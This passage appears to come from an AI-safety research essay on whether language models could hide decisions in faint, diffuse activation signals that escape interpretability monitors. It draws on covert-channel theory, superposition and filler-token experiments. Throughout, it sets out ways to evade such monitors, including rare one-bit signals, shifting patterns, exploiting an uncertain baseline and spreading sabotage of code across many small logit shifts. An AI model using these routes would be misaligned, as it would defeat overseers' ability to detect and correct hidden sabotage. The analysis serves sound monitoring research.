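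Evidence on how neatly models separate their channels is mixed. *Talking Heads* (2024) found attention heads that communicate through one or two dimensions of the residual stream, and located those dimensions in the weights. The method worked for two of the three ways one head can influence another. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that channels might overlap with no clear geometric boundary between them. If so, any mixture of two channels could also be a channel, and a list of candidate codes would have no obvious end.

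A different approach splits the weights themselves into meaningful parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. They train the pieces so that, for any given input, all but a few can be deleted without changing the output. During training, a search algorithm looks for the most damaging combination of deletions. This would penalise a decomposition that labelled a thousand pieces unimportant if deleting them together changed the model's answer. Tests of single components make this error with diffuse signals.

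The resulting pieces are natural candidates for codes, and many are easy to interpret. In attention layers they typically extend over several heads, so someone inspecting one head at a time would see only fragments. But the method assumes that a model uses a small part of its machinery for each input, and a computation that needed thousands of pieces every time would not fit that assumption well. Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla.

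## How repeated use and an uncertain baseline change detection

A deployed model may handle millions of requests, which gives a monitor many activations to examine. Faint signals add up over many observations, so repetition helps when the monitor has an exact baseline for ordinary activity. It can help much less when the baseline is slightly wrong. Research on covert communication covers both cases.

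### Covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program so that it can't leak its user's data to the program's owner. He used the term covert channel for a path that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program could vary how heavily it uses the computer's disk, and a second program could read the message from changes in the system's speed. Such a channel is noisy, but with suitable coding it can carry information reliably as long as the first program has some effect on the system, however small, though the rate may be very low.

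Information can also leak through a legitimate channel, such as the bill sent to the program's owner. Lampson thought that restricting the bill's form could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. Where blocking a covert channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting its capacity instead.

Later researchers studied how much a sender can transmit before somebody notices. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) explains the usual setting with a prisoner, Alice, who wants to phone Bob outside. The warden, Willie, will take her phone as soon as he detects a transmission, whatever she says. Armies had long used spread-spectrum radio to hide transmissions without knowing how often it would fail.

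Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the warden raises a false alarm and $\beta$ the probability that the warden misses a real transmission. Guessing gives $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so a transmission is covert if $\alpha + \beta$ is close to 1 even for the warden's best test. In a language model, the monitor would be the warden, and each component of each activation would count as one use of the channel.

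### The square-root law

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved that a sender can transmit on the order of $\sqrt n$ bits in $n$ uses of a noisy channel while keeping $\alpha + \beta$ as close to 1 as desired. If the message grows faster than $\sqrt n$, either the warden eventually detects it almost without error or the receiver can't decode it reliably. With a hundred times as many uses, the sender can therefore hide only ten times as many bits.

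The law holds because the receiver and the warden benefit differently from a stronger signal. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$ and the signal have average power $P$ per use, where power is the square of amplitude. The warden doesn't have the code, so the signal looks to him like a slight increase in the noise.

1. Relative entropy measures how easily samples reveal which of two distributions produced them. For noise with and without a weak signal, it is about $P^2/4\sigma^4$ per use.
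2. Relative entropy adds up over independent uses, giving $nP^2/4\sigma^4$ in total.
3. A standard inequality turns this total into a limit on the warden's errors:

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \frac{P}{2\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac n2}.$$

4. To keep the right-hand side constant as $n$ grows, the sender must reduce $P$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.
5. The receiver has the code and gains information in proportion to $P$, not $P^2$. Over $n$ uses it receives an amount proportional to $n \times 1/\sqrt n = \sqrt n$.

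The proof in the other direction needs only an energy test, which averages the squares of the $n$ observed values. With noise alone, this average typically varies by $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$. If $P$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the signal eventually raises the average by more than this variation, whatever code the sender uses. If $P$ shrinks at least that fast, the receiver gets no more than about $\sqrt n$ bits.

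For noise of variance 1, keeping the bound at 0.9 over 10,000 uses limits the amplitude to about 0.053, which allows at most about 20 bits. Over 100 activations with 10,000 components each, the amplitude must fall to 0.017, and the total is about 200 bits, or two per activation. Over 10,000 such activations, the rate falls to one bit for every five activations.

### Secret codes and known noise

The law assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret. The warden may know how they generated their code and how strong the signal is, but not the code itself. Bash and colleagues use each codebook for a single message. Their simplest scheme needs a secret of about $n$ bits for a message of about $\sqrt n$ bits, while a more elaborate scheme needs a secret of only about $\sqrt n \log n$ bits. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng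 (2015) add that covert communication is impossible without a secret key if the warden sees exactly what the receiver sees. They also point out that reusing a code makes detection more likely.

Another assumption is that the signal is added to the channel's usual noise. Wang and colleagues show that the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to $n$ if the sender can imitate the channel's idle state exactly. In their example, an idle transmitter produces a random stream of two equally likely symbols, and a coded message can have the same statistics. A network would be similar if some of its components normally varied at random and the signal replaced this variation instead of adding to it. The total energy would not change, so an energy test would not detect the signal, and a monitor would have to look for the code in the weights.

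The warden must also know the distribution of the noise. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) extends the limit to many kinds of noise besides normally distributed noise. Covert communication is impossible when the noise is uniform (equally likely to take any value in a fixed range), because an added signal would sometimes push the total outside that range. The paper names uncertainty about the noise as a case where the square-root law may fail.

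Steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary files such as images, has a matching law. A sender can safely change about $\sqrt n$ of a file's $n$ elements, enough to hide about $\sqrt n \log n$ bits. The $\log n$ factor arises because the receiver reads the file without noise. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports that results from four detection methods closely matched the law for files and messages of various sizes. A sender who could perfectly reproduce the statistics of innocent files could hide an amount proportional to $n$, but *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* notes that in practice neither the sender nor the warden knows those statistics perfectly. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) therefore describes the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

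A monitor usually knows a good deal about the activity it is watching. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, give the warden all the information it could physically obtain about the ordinary traffic on a channel. The warden subtracts its best estimate of this traffic and tests what remains. The greatest number of bits that can pass is then approximately

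$$B = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_B^2 \ln 2}\sqrt{\delta n},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance left after the subtraction, $\sigma_B^2$ is the receiver's noise variance and $\delta$ is the total relative entropy that the sender allows. Better side information therefore reduces the number of hidden bits without changing the square root.

In the running example, a monitor that could predict 90% of the noise variance could subtract its prediction and reduce the variance from 1 to 0.1. The energy test on a single activation would then shift by 7 standard deviations instead of 0.7, as long as the subtraction left the signal intact. The monitor needs an estimate of what the activation would have been without any hidden signal. Running the network again doesn't provide one, because the prompt and the weights usually determine every activation, so the second run reproduces the signal too.

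### One hundred observations

In the running example, each of 10,000 components has noise with standard deviation 1 and a signal of either +0.1 or −0.1. If the monitor collects 100 such observations, how much they help depends on whether the signal has the same pattern each time.

Even if every observation has a fresh random pattern, which is the best case for the sender, a monitor that knows the baseline can detect the signal by adding up the energy of all 1,000,000 values. At baseline, this sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2{,}000{,}000} \approx 1{,}414$. The signal adds 100 per observation, or 10,000 in total, which is about 7 standard deviations. The shift in standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of observations, so 18 observations would be enough for a shift of 3.

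If the pattern is fixed and always has the same sign, the monitor can do much better by averaging the observations component by component. Averaging reduces the noise from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the signal at 0.1. Once the noise is rescaled to 1, the signal adds 10,000 to the sum of squares, which is about 71 times the sum's standard deviation of 141.

However, a signal that never changes can't convey to later layers which of two decisions to make. If the pattern is fixed but its sign changes with the decision, the positive and negative cases cancel in the average. The monitor can instead take the dot product of each pair of observations. The signal contributes +100 if the two decisions match and −100 if they differ, while the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 100. A single pair is weak evidence, but 100 observations form 4,950 pairs, and the signal divides the observations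 consistently into two groups.

Principal component analysis detects this kind of consistency through the largest eigenvalue of the observations' covariance matrix, which is the variance along its top-ranked direction. For $N$ components, $m$ observations and a signal of energy $E$, random-matrix theory predicts a largest eigenvalue of about

$$\lambda_{\text{noise}} = \left(1+\sqrt{N/m}\right)^2 = 121, \qquad \lambda_{\text{signal}} = (1+E)\left(1+\frac{N}{mE}\right) = 202.$$

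The noise value is far above the true variance of 1 because there are many more components than observations, so some direction always seems to vary a lot by chance. The largest variance that chance produces typically fluctuates by less than 1, so a value of 202 is clearly not noise. The second formula applies only when $E$ is greater than $\sqrt{N/m}$, which is 10 here, because a weaker signal would not stand out from the noise.

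The analysis also recovers much of the code, finding a direction that has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with it. Used as a matched filter on new activations, this direction would give readings of about 7 standard deviations, compared with 10 for the exact code. The monitor would still have to work out what the two groups mean, but it would not need to search the weights or have examples labelled with the hidden decision.

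### Fixed weights and changing patterns

A trained network has the same weights for every prompt, so the simplest way for it to send a signal is to write and read along the same direction each time. Reusing a single code indefinitely favours the monitor, because the secrecy assumed in the square-root law depends on fresh codes.

The pattern could still vary with context. Attention and nonlinear functions allow a layer to write in different directions for different prompts, so a network might use one pattern in legal documents and another in computer code. Later layers would have to read the right pattern, so the activations would also have to indicate which one was in use. A monitor designed around the mechanism could follow the changes, but one based only on the statistics would detect a mixture of patterns.

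Suppose the network uses $K$ unrelated patterns equally often. Each adds only $E/K$ to the variance along its direction, and principal component analysis needs $E/K$ to be greater than $\sqrt{N/m}$. In the running example, this takes more than $K^2$ observations, so ten patterns require more than 100 and a thousand require more than a million. The energy test needs 18 observations however many patterns there are, so changing the pattern offers lasting protection only if something also prevents the energy test from working.

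### Decisions that need only one bit

The square-root law limits how much information can pass, but choosing between helping and sabotaging a task takes only one bit. So reducing a channel to a few bits may not be enough, as with Lampson's bill.

Suppose the signal for one decision has a total energy of 25. A matched filter reads it at 5 standard deviations and mistakes one decision for the other about once in 3.5 million cases. If the signal is spread over 10,000 components, its amplitude is 0.05 per component, and the bound above keeps the warden's error sum at 0.91 or more. If it is spread over a million components, the amplitude is 0.005 and the sum is at least 0.99. A single bit can therefore become harder to detect as the channel grows, while a receiver that has the code can still read it just as easily.

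This protection weakens when the model makes many decisions in the same way. If a signal of energy 25 accompanied every activation, about 800 observations would shift the energy test by 5 standard deviations, even if the pattern changed each time. With a fixed pattern, the signal would begin to separate from the noise after 16 observations.

A model could avoid this accumulation by sending a signal only when it departs from normal behaviour, so that the absence of a signal means "carry on". If the signal in the running example, which has an energy of 100, appeared in one activation out of 10,000, it would shift the summed energy test by only 0.007 standard deviations. Principal component analysis would detect the pattern only if it appeared in more than about 100 of them. The one-bit objection is therefore much stronger for a rare decision than for routine hidden reasoning, and collecting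 more ordinary activity does not answer it.

### An uncertain baseline

The calculations so far use an exact value for the baseline noise variance. In the running example, the signal raises the variance of each component from 1 to 1.01. Suppose instead that the baseline could be anywhere between 0.995 and 1.005. If the monitor measures a variance of 1.005, the baseline may be 1.005 with no signal, or 0.995 with a signal that adds 0.01. More observations would make the measurement more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

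Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, call this kind of limit an SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. Below the wall, a detector can't work reliably however long it observes. If the true variance may be higher or lower than the assumed value by a factor of $\rho$, the wall for the energy test is

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{wall}} = \rho - \frac1\rho.$$

For $\rho = 1.005$, this is just under 0.01, so an uncertainty of about half a percent either way is enough to hide the signal. If the fresh patterns were normally distributed, the data would have exactly the same distribution under both explanations, so no statistical test on those values could distinguish them.

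The same uncertainty hardly affects tests that exploit a fixed pattern:

| Pattern over 100 observations | Test | With an exact baseline | With variance uncertain by 0.5% either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| New each time | Energy test on the sum | 7 standard deviations | Unreliable, however many observations |
| Fixed, same sign | Energy test on the average | 71 standard deviations | Almost unchanged |
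| Fixed, changing sign | Largest eigenvalue | 202, against 121 for noise | Almost unchanged |

Simulations of radio receivers in *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) show the same contrast. When the receiver knew the noise variance exactly, the energy test did slightly better than the eigenvalue tests. When the variance was uncertain by 0.5 to 2 decibels, or roughly 12% to 58%, the energy test produced far more false alarms than the intended 10%. More samples hardly improved its detection rate, while the eigenvalue tests continued to improve.

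An eigenvalue test can divide the largest eigenvalue by the smallest, which cancels out an unknown overall noise level. But Bollig, Disch and colleagues proved in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (2016) that this test still has an SNR wall if the monitor is uncertain how strongly the noise in different measurements is correlated. For example, if the noise in two receivers has a correlation of 0.1, the ratio is $1.1/0.9 \approx 1.22$ with no signal present. A shared signal with 11% of the noise power would give the same ratio in uncorrelated noise.

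This weakness matters for language models because their activations are strongly correlated. The signal in the running example raises the variance along its own direction from 1 to 101, which would be easy to spot if every other direction had a variance of 1. In a real model, massive activations and dense features already make some directions vary far more than others. A large eigenvalue is therefore suspicious only if it was absent from the baseline, and even then it might come from a new topic or language in the prompts. The test on averages has a similar problem because it requires knowing the usual mean of every component.

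Whether an uncertainty of half a percent is realistic depends on its source. Sampling error is small in the running example, since 100 clean observations would determine the average variance to within about 0.14%. Random variation between prompts also averages out. If the overall variance fluctuated independently by 5% from one prompt to the next, the average over 10,000 prompts would be uncertain by only 0.05%. But a lasting difference between the calibration prompts and those the model later receives does not average out, and it could easily exceed half a percent.

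Lasting uncertainty about the baseline can also remove the square-root limit. Yan and colleagues describe results in which a jammer transmits noise of varying power, so the warden can't tell whether extra energy comes from the jammer or the sender. The number of hidden bits can then grow in proportion to $n$. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude such uncertainty from their theorem for this reason. In a language model, ordinary computation could act like a jammer if its energy varied between kinds of task in ways the monitor could not predict.

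Calibration data may also contain the hidden signal. If a model already sends the signal on the prompts used to measure the baseline, its operators will record the raised variance as normal. A later comparison with that baseline would reveal a change in how often or how strongly the model sends the signal, but not the signal's existence.

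## Whether a network can compute with diffuse signals

The argument's fourth premise is that a network can compute with a diffuse signal over several steps without producing a large value that a sparse monitor would report. Computing with a signal is harder than storing it or carrying it from one layer to the next.

### Storing, carrying and computing

A network can store a signal in any direction that overlaps little with the others in use. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of features. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a signal stays there until a layer cancels it. A later layer can collect the signal in one linear step, like a matched filter.

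But any chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single weighted sum, in which one signal can't change the effect of another. A rule like "approve if exactly one of two conditions holds" therefore needs a nonlinear step, such as a neuron's activation function or the softmax that sets attention weights.

A nonlinear step is reliable only if its inputs exceed the interference by some margin. Without interference, three neurons can compute $x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is positive exactly when both are. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore goes too far in stating that no MLP layer, however wide, can make "both are positive" readable with a threshold when the numbers can be arbitrarily close to zero. But if interference can shift $x_1$ by 0.01, no later step can determine whether a value of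 0.001 was originally positive.

Hänni and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition. A feature $f$, equal to 0 or 1, is readable with error $\varepsilon$ if some weighted sum of the activation $a$ always comes close to it:

$$|r \cdot a - f| < \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the readings of two features add up to more than 1.5 if both are present and less than 1.5 otherwise, so one neuron can compute the logical AND of the two features.

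### Partial gathering

Gathering a signal means adding its parts into one number. Suppose two hidden signals each have an energy of 100, as in the running example, and the network must compute whether they have the same sign. A neuron that gathered all of one signal would detect it at 10 standard deviations.

A network can compute with diffuse signals without gathering them completely. Suppose each of 100 neurons reads a direction that only slightly matches the two signals' codes, so that each signal shifts the neuron's input by 1 standard deviation. After a ReLU, a weighted sum of the 100 outputs separates agreement between the signals from disagreement by about 4.7 standard deviations. With half a million neurons, the max test's threshold is 5.1 standard deviations, and at least one of these 100 inputs would cross it only about 5% of the time.

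If 10,000 neurons share the work, each signal moves an input by only 0.1, and the result falls to about 0.7 standard deviations, which gives the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The result weakens because a ReLU, once noise is averaged out, responds almost linearly to small changes, and the part of its output that depends on both signals together shrinks with the square of their size. A network can combine signals without one conspicuous value, but there is a limit to how many neurons can share the work.

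A monitor could also find the 100 neurons. The result of an energy test on that group alone would shift by about 14 standard deviations, but choosing the group in advance is difficult. Repeated use would also make the directions these neurons read stand out in principal component analysis.

### How interference grows

When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit for this cross-talk. With $F$ features in $d$ dimensions and a reading of 1 for each feature's own strength, the mean square of the cross-talk between pairs is at least

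$$W = \frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}.$$

For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cross-talk is at least about 0.015. If 60 features are active at full strength and their cross-talk has random signs, it adds up to about 0.12. With 1,000 active features it reaches about 0.48, so a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 would often fail. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the cross-talk from 60 active features adds up to about 0.9.

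Guaranteed readings need so much width because they must hold in the worst case. With cross-talk of about $1/\sqrt d$ per feature, $k$ active features can produce an error of $k/\sqrt d$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that a fixed linear readout can't do much better than this quadratic growth. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the readout hardly helps. More elaborate decoding methods need width only roughly proportional to $k$, but a single neuron can't carry them out.

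Random directions come very close to the minimum average cross-talk, but learned ones don't come quite as close. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from MLP layers, and found mean-square cross-talk 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. In all 40, it also took 4 to 40 fewer active features than with random directions before at least one feature couldn't be read correctly by any linear readout. This second result is also a worst case and doesn't measure how often readings fail on ordinary text.

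### Constructions that share neurons

Researchers have designed networks that compute many functions with features in superposition. A simple way to compute the AND of every pair among 1,000 features takes one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues share the neurons instead:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1, so that it fires only if at least two of its features are active.
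3. To read the AND of two features, average the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to each feature with a probability of 1/20. About 25 neurons are then connected to both features in any given pair. If only one feature of the pair is active, the correct reading is 0, but every other active feature activates about 1/20 of those neurons. The average false reading is 0.1 with two other active features and 0.5 with ten.

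Errors can also multiply from layer to layer. After each step, Hänni and colleagues insert a layer that pushes readings back towards clean values. They estimate that a logical circuit with $m$ gates per layer, at most $s$ of them active at once, then needs a network width of about $m^{2/3}s^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling $s$ therefore quadruples the width. Bushnaq and Mendel, in *Circuits in Superposition*, extend the framework from logic gates to many small networks packed into a larger one.

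In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) construct a network whose inputs and outputs are both in superposition. For each AND, the network routes the two inputs to a shared set of neurons, averages over that set, and writes the result back in compressed form. Thresholds then round slightly wrong values to exactly 0 or 1, so the process can repeat for any number of layers without accumulating errors. The network needs about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons for $m'$ outputs.

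### Limits on computing

Adler and Shavit also prove that no construction can do much better. Their proof counts the functions that one architecture must be able to compute when only its parameters change. A list of $m'$ different ANDs can appear in $m'!$ orders, and each order needs its own setting of the parameters. The parameters must therefore contain at least

$$\log_2(m'!) \approx m' \log_2 m' - 1.44\,m'$$

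bits, which is about 18.5 million for a million outputs. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ parameters, so with a fixed number of bits per parameter, the number of outputs it can compute is at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$. Storing, by contrast, allows a number of features that is exponential in $n$.

This limit is real, but it leaves room for hidden decisions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the limit applies to architectures able to compute a whole family of functions, and that a particular function can need much less. A network may need only a few AND operations to decide whether to sabotage a task.

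The number of active features is a more serious constraint on these designs. Adler and Shavit's basic version allows two active features, and extending it to $v$ multiplies the number of neurons by about $v2^v\log m$, where $m$ is the number of input features. The factor $v2^v$ is 8 for two and 10,240 for ten. It would be about $7 \times 10^{19}$ for the roughly 60 features active on an average token in one of the autoencoders described earlier. Other designs may scale better, as Hänni and colleagues' does, but many of their guarantees concern very large networks. According to the survey, one of their width formulas contains $\log^8 m$, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

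In these constructions, the neurons that hold the result of an AND fire at about full strength when it is true, and the correction steps restore values that have become too weak or too strong. A monitor would detect these neurons firing, but one neuron's activity wouldn't show which of its many functions was responsible. The theory therefore supports computation in shared neurons much better than computation with signals below every threshold.

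Hänni and colleagues prove that some computed features are spread very thinly across neurons. In a wide enough MLP layer with random weights, a weighted sum over all the neurons can recover the AND of any pair of features. Nothing in a random network uses these ANDs, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model relies on what the probe found. To use an AND in a nonlinear step, a later layer would have to at least partially gather its signal from across the neurons.

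Experiments on small networks give some evidence that training can find computations in which inputs share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. When trained with squared error, the network handled half of the inputs well and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. This is a much smaller scale of sharing than a signal divided among thousands of neurons.

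### The bottleneck argument

A computation may be diffuse inside the network, but its result must eventually affect the output. The bottleneck argument holds that a monitor can catch it there:

1. A decision affects a model's text only by changing the differences between logits.
2. Each difference is a single weighted sum over the final residual stream, so the model must gather a diffuse signal into that sum.
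3. A monitor with access to the activations and weights can compute the same sum.
4. The monitor can therefore see the decision at that point.

For a choice between "approve" and "refuse", the sum is

$$\Delta = (u_{\text{approve}} - u_{\text{refuse}}) \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the final activation after rescaling and each $u$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for that word. The monitor knows both rows, so it has no secret code to find.

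The first premise is true for each token, but one decision can affect many tokens. Suppose a model weakens a computer program by shifting 500 evenly balanced choices of code by 0.2 logits each toward the worse option. The chance of the worse option rises from 50% to 55% each time, so the program contains about 25 more bad choices. No single $\Delta$ would look remarkable. To detect this, the monitor would have to know which options were worse and add up the shifts over the whole program.

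The second and third premises follow from how transformers work. The fourth is true but has limited force, because the monitor detects that the model is about to write "approve" only just before the model writes it. Detecting the reason would require reading an earlier step. The argument is therefore most useful when a hidden decision takes several nonlinear steps, because each step requires the diffuse signal to be at least partly gathered.

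### Many weak contributions to the output

The parts of a signal might not combine until the output. In the earlier example, 5,000 components each added 0.001 logits, which together moved a choice by 5 logits. A monitor that ranks individual contributions would miss this shift.

But all the contributions have to point partly along $u_{\text{approve}} - u_{\text{refuse}}$, and a monitor can measure their total along that direction after every layer. If every layer contributes equally, the total is already 2.5 logits halfway through the network.

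Direct addition also limits what the model can compute, because neurons that only add to the output can't use one another's results. Each can respond to the prompt and to any features that earlier layers have computed, so the total may still reflect a complicated judgement. But if that judgement depends on earlier steps, the signals from those steps would still have to be gathered. Direct addition could therefore hide the last step of a decision, or a decision that takes only one step, but not a long chain of reasoning.

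### Directions missing from the dictionary

Even after a network gathers a diffuse signal into one direction, a sparse autoencoder or the Jacobian lens may miss it, because the signal is large only in a dictionary that includes that direction.

Checking every neuron's input avoids part of this problem, but not when the computation is spread across 100 neurons. An attention head can also gather a signal by comparing two vectors and using the result to set an attention weight. A complete monitor would have to examine those comparisons too.

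Even a large value may have no obvious meaning. If an unfamiliar neuron has a high input in 1% of legal documents, the model's operators know which neuron to study, but they still have to find out what it does. This is the most serious objection for monitors that describe a model's thoughts in words, but it is less serious for a monitor that only needs to detect a change from the baseline.

### Gathering that happens too late

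A model might gather a signal only in its last few layers, when the decision is almost complete. A monitor could still act on it, because software can hold back a token or a command until the monitor finishes checking. But the monitor would reveal little about the reasons for the decision and give no warning during earlier layers.

How late gathering happens depends on the task. In the Jacobian lens experiments described earlier, swapping an unspoken intermediate concept took effect sooner than swapping the final answer. An experiment on filler tokens shows more directly when intermediate results appear.

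### The filler-token experiment

Filler tokens are tokens with no useful content, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested whether large models use them for hidden work. They studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 with a trillion, on four kinds of problem:

- **One fact:** add a given number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died.
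- **Two facts:** add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.
- **Letters:** find a particular letter in the name of a city or element that the question only describes.
- **Equations:** solve a chain of equations with invented variable names.

Dots, counting and the alphabet all improved DeepSeek V3's answers on one-fact problems. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help. Kimi K2 improved from 27% to 36% on two-fact problems, from 69% to 75% on letter problems and from 18% to 36% on equations.

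To find out what the models were doing, Brauer and colleagues read the activations at the filler positions:

1. Apply the unembedding matrix to the activations in the second half of the layers. This method, called the logit lens, gives a probability for every token.
2. Subtract each token's average probability over many examples, so that tokens that always score highly don't dominate.
3. Add up the scores over all layers and filler positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
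4. Ask another language model to guess the intermediate result from this list, without seeing the question or the answer.

Step 3 pools evidence that is weak at any one position but consistent across many. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V3. The last two columns include only problems that the model answered correctly, and when there were two facts, both had to be among the top two.

| Problem | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler | Hidden result in the top two tokens | In the top two guesses of Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
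|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 54% | 72% | 85% | 94% |
| Two facts | 21% | 24% | 35% | 82% |
| Letters | 61% | 70% | 67% | 93% |
| Equations | 31% | 61% | 82% | 83% |

Sonnet's advantage came partly from related words in the list, such as the names of elements. When Brauer and colleagues removed everything except numbers, Sonnet's success rate on two facts fell from 82% to 36%. The equations had no such context, and Sonnet added almost nothing there.

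On two-fact problems, the first fact appeared early in the filler and the second later. Their sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both facts were still present but the sum was missing. A monitor could therefore have read both facts well before the sum appeared, which partly answers the objection about late gathering.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on this information. They took the stored attention data at the filler positions from one problem and inserted it into another that had the same given number but needed a different fact. With 100 dots, the answer to the first problem rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On two-fact problems with 50 dots, transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens most often showed the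 first fact produced 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole region, while the other 41 positions had little effect. So most of the information that mattered was at positions where the lens could read it.

These results show that computation that doesn't appear in a model's text can be easy to find in its activations, but they don't test signals that are also faint in the activations. The problems had intermediate results that were easy to name, and nobody had trained the models to avoid the readout. Brauer and colleagues note that the lens can't detect computation in attention patterns or in directions that don't affect the vocabulary scores. It might also miss an intention with no clear name, or activity that training had made look harmless.

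### Opaque serial depth

Long reasoning faces a further limit, because a transformer can take only a fixed number of steps before it produces a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are its tokens, including those in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer.

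The measure counts operations that must happen one after another, so any number of parallel operations count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, since the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. As an example, consider a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a ReLU.
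- The second takes 4, a multiplication, two rounds of addition and a ReLU.
- The output takes 3, a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

The total is 9. Formally, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from the model's actual operations. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, each at its maximum text length. The bounds grow slowly with text length. For the largest model, the bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 adds only 140 steps.

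Many of the steps are ordinary arithmetic, such as the 12 rounds it takes to add 4,096 numbers, so a bound of 11,662 steps doesn't mean that Gemma can reason through 11,662 separate ideas. Still, a calculation that needs more dependent steps than the bound allows can't happen between two tokens, so the model must write down intermediate results, where a monitor can read them.

The limit restricts long hidden plans much more than short decisions. Choosing whether to insert a flaw could take a few steps, and the model could act on that choice thousands of tokens later, because attention lets later tokens read activations from earlier ones. But information can't return from a late layer to an earlier one without passing through a token, so filler tokens give a model more room for parallel work without adding much depth. Consistent with this, Brauer and colleagues found that the computation over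 dots resembled the model's usual single pass spread over more positions, not a written step-by-step solution.

The bound also relies on the text being readable. If a model hid intermediate results in its choice of words, a monitor couldn't understand them, and the true opaque depth would be greater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers could in principle do this, and that deciding which points are readable takes judgement.

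Other designs allow much longer hidden computations. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width of the activations, and $C$ the number of reasoning steps before the answer:

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with readable tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which passes activations from token to token | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that reasons in activations instead of words | $LC(\log T + \log D)$ |
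| Model with an unreadable permanent memory | No limit set by $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

If the largest Gemma 3 model reasoned in activations for 1,000 steps, its bound would rise about a thousandfold, to nearly 12 million. A monitor could no longer rely on written intermediate results, but the diffuse signal would still have to be at least partly gathered in the activations for each nonlinear step.

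## Whether training would produce hidden diffuse signals

The argument's fifth premise is that a diffuse signal would end up in the part of a model's internal state that a sparse monitor discards. Ordinary training could produce such a signal as a by-product, training could select for it if the monitor's readings affect what is rewarded, or a developer could plant it.

### Subliminal learning

The best-studied by-product of this kind is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A language model picks up a trait from another model's output, even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran the standard experiment as follows:

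1. Give a teacher model a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) saying that it loves a certain animal.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
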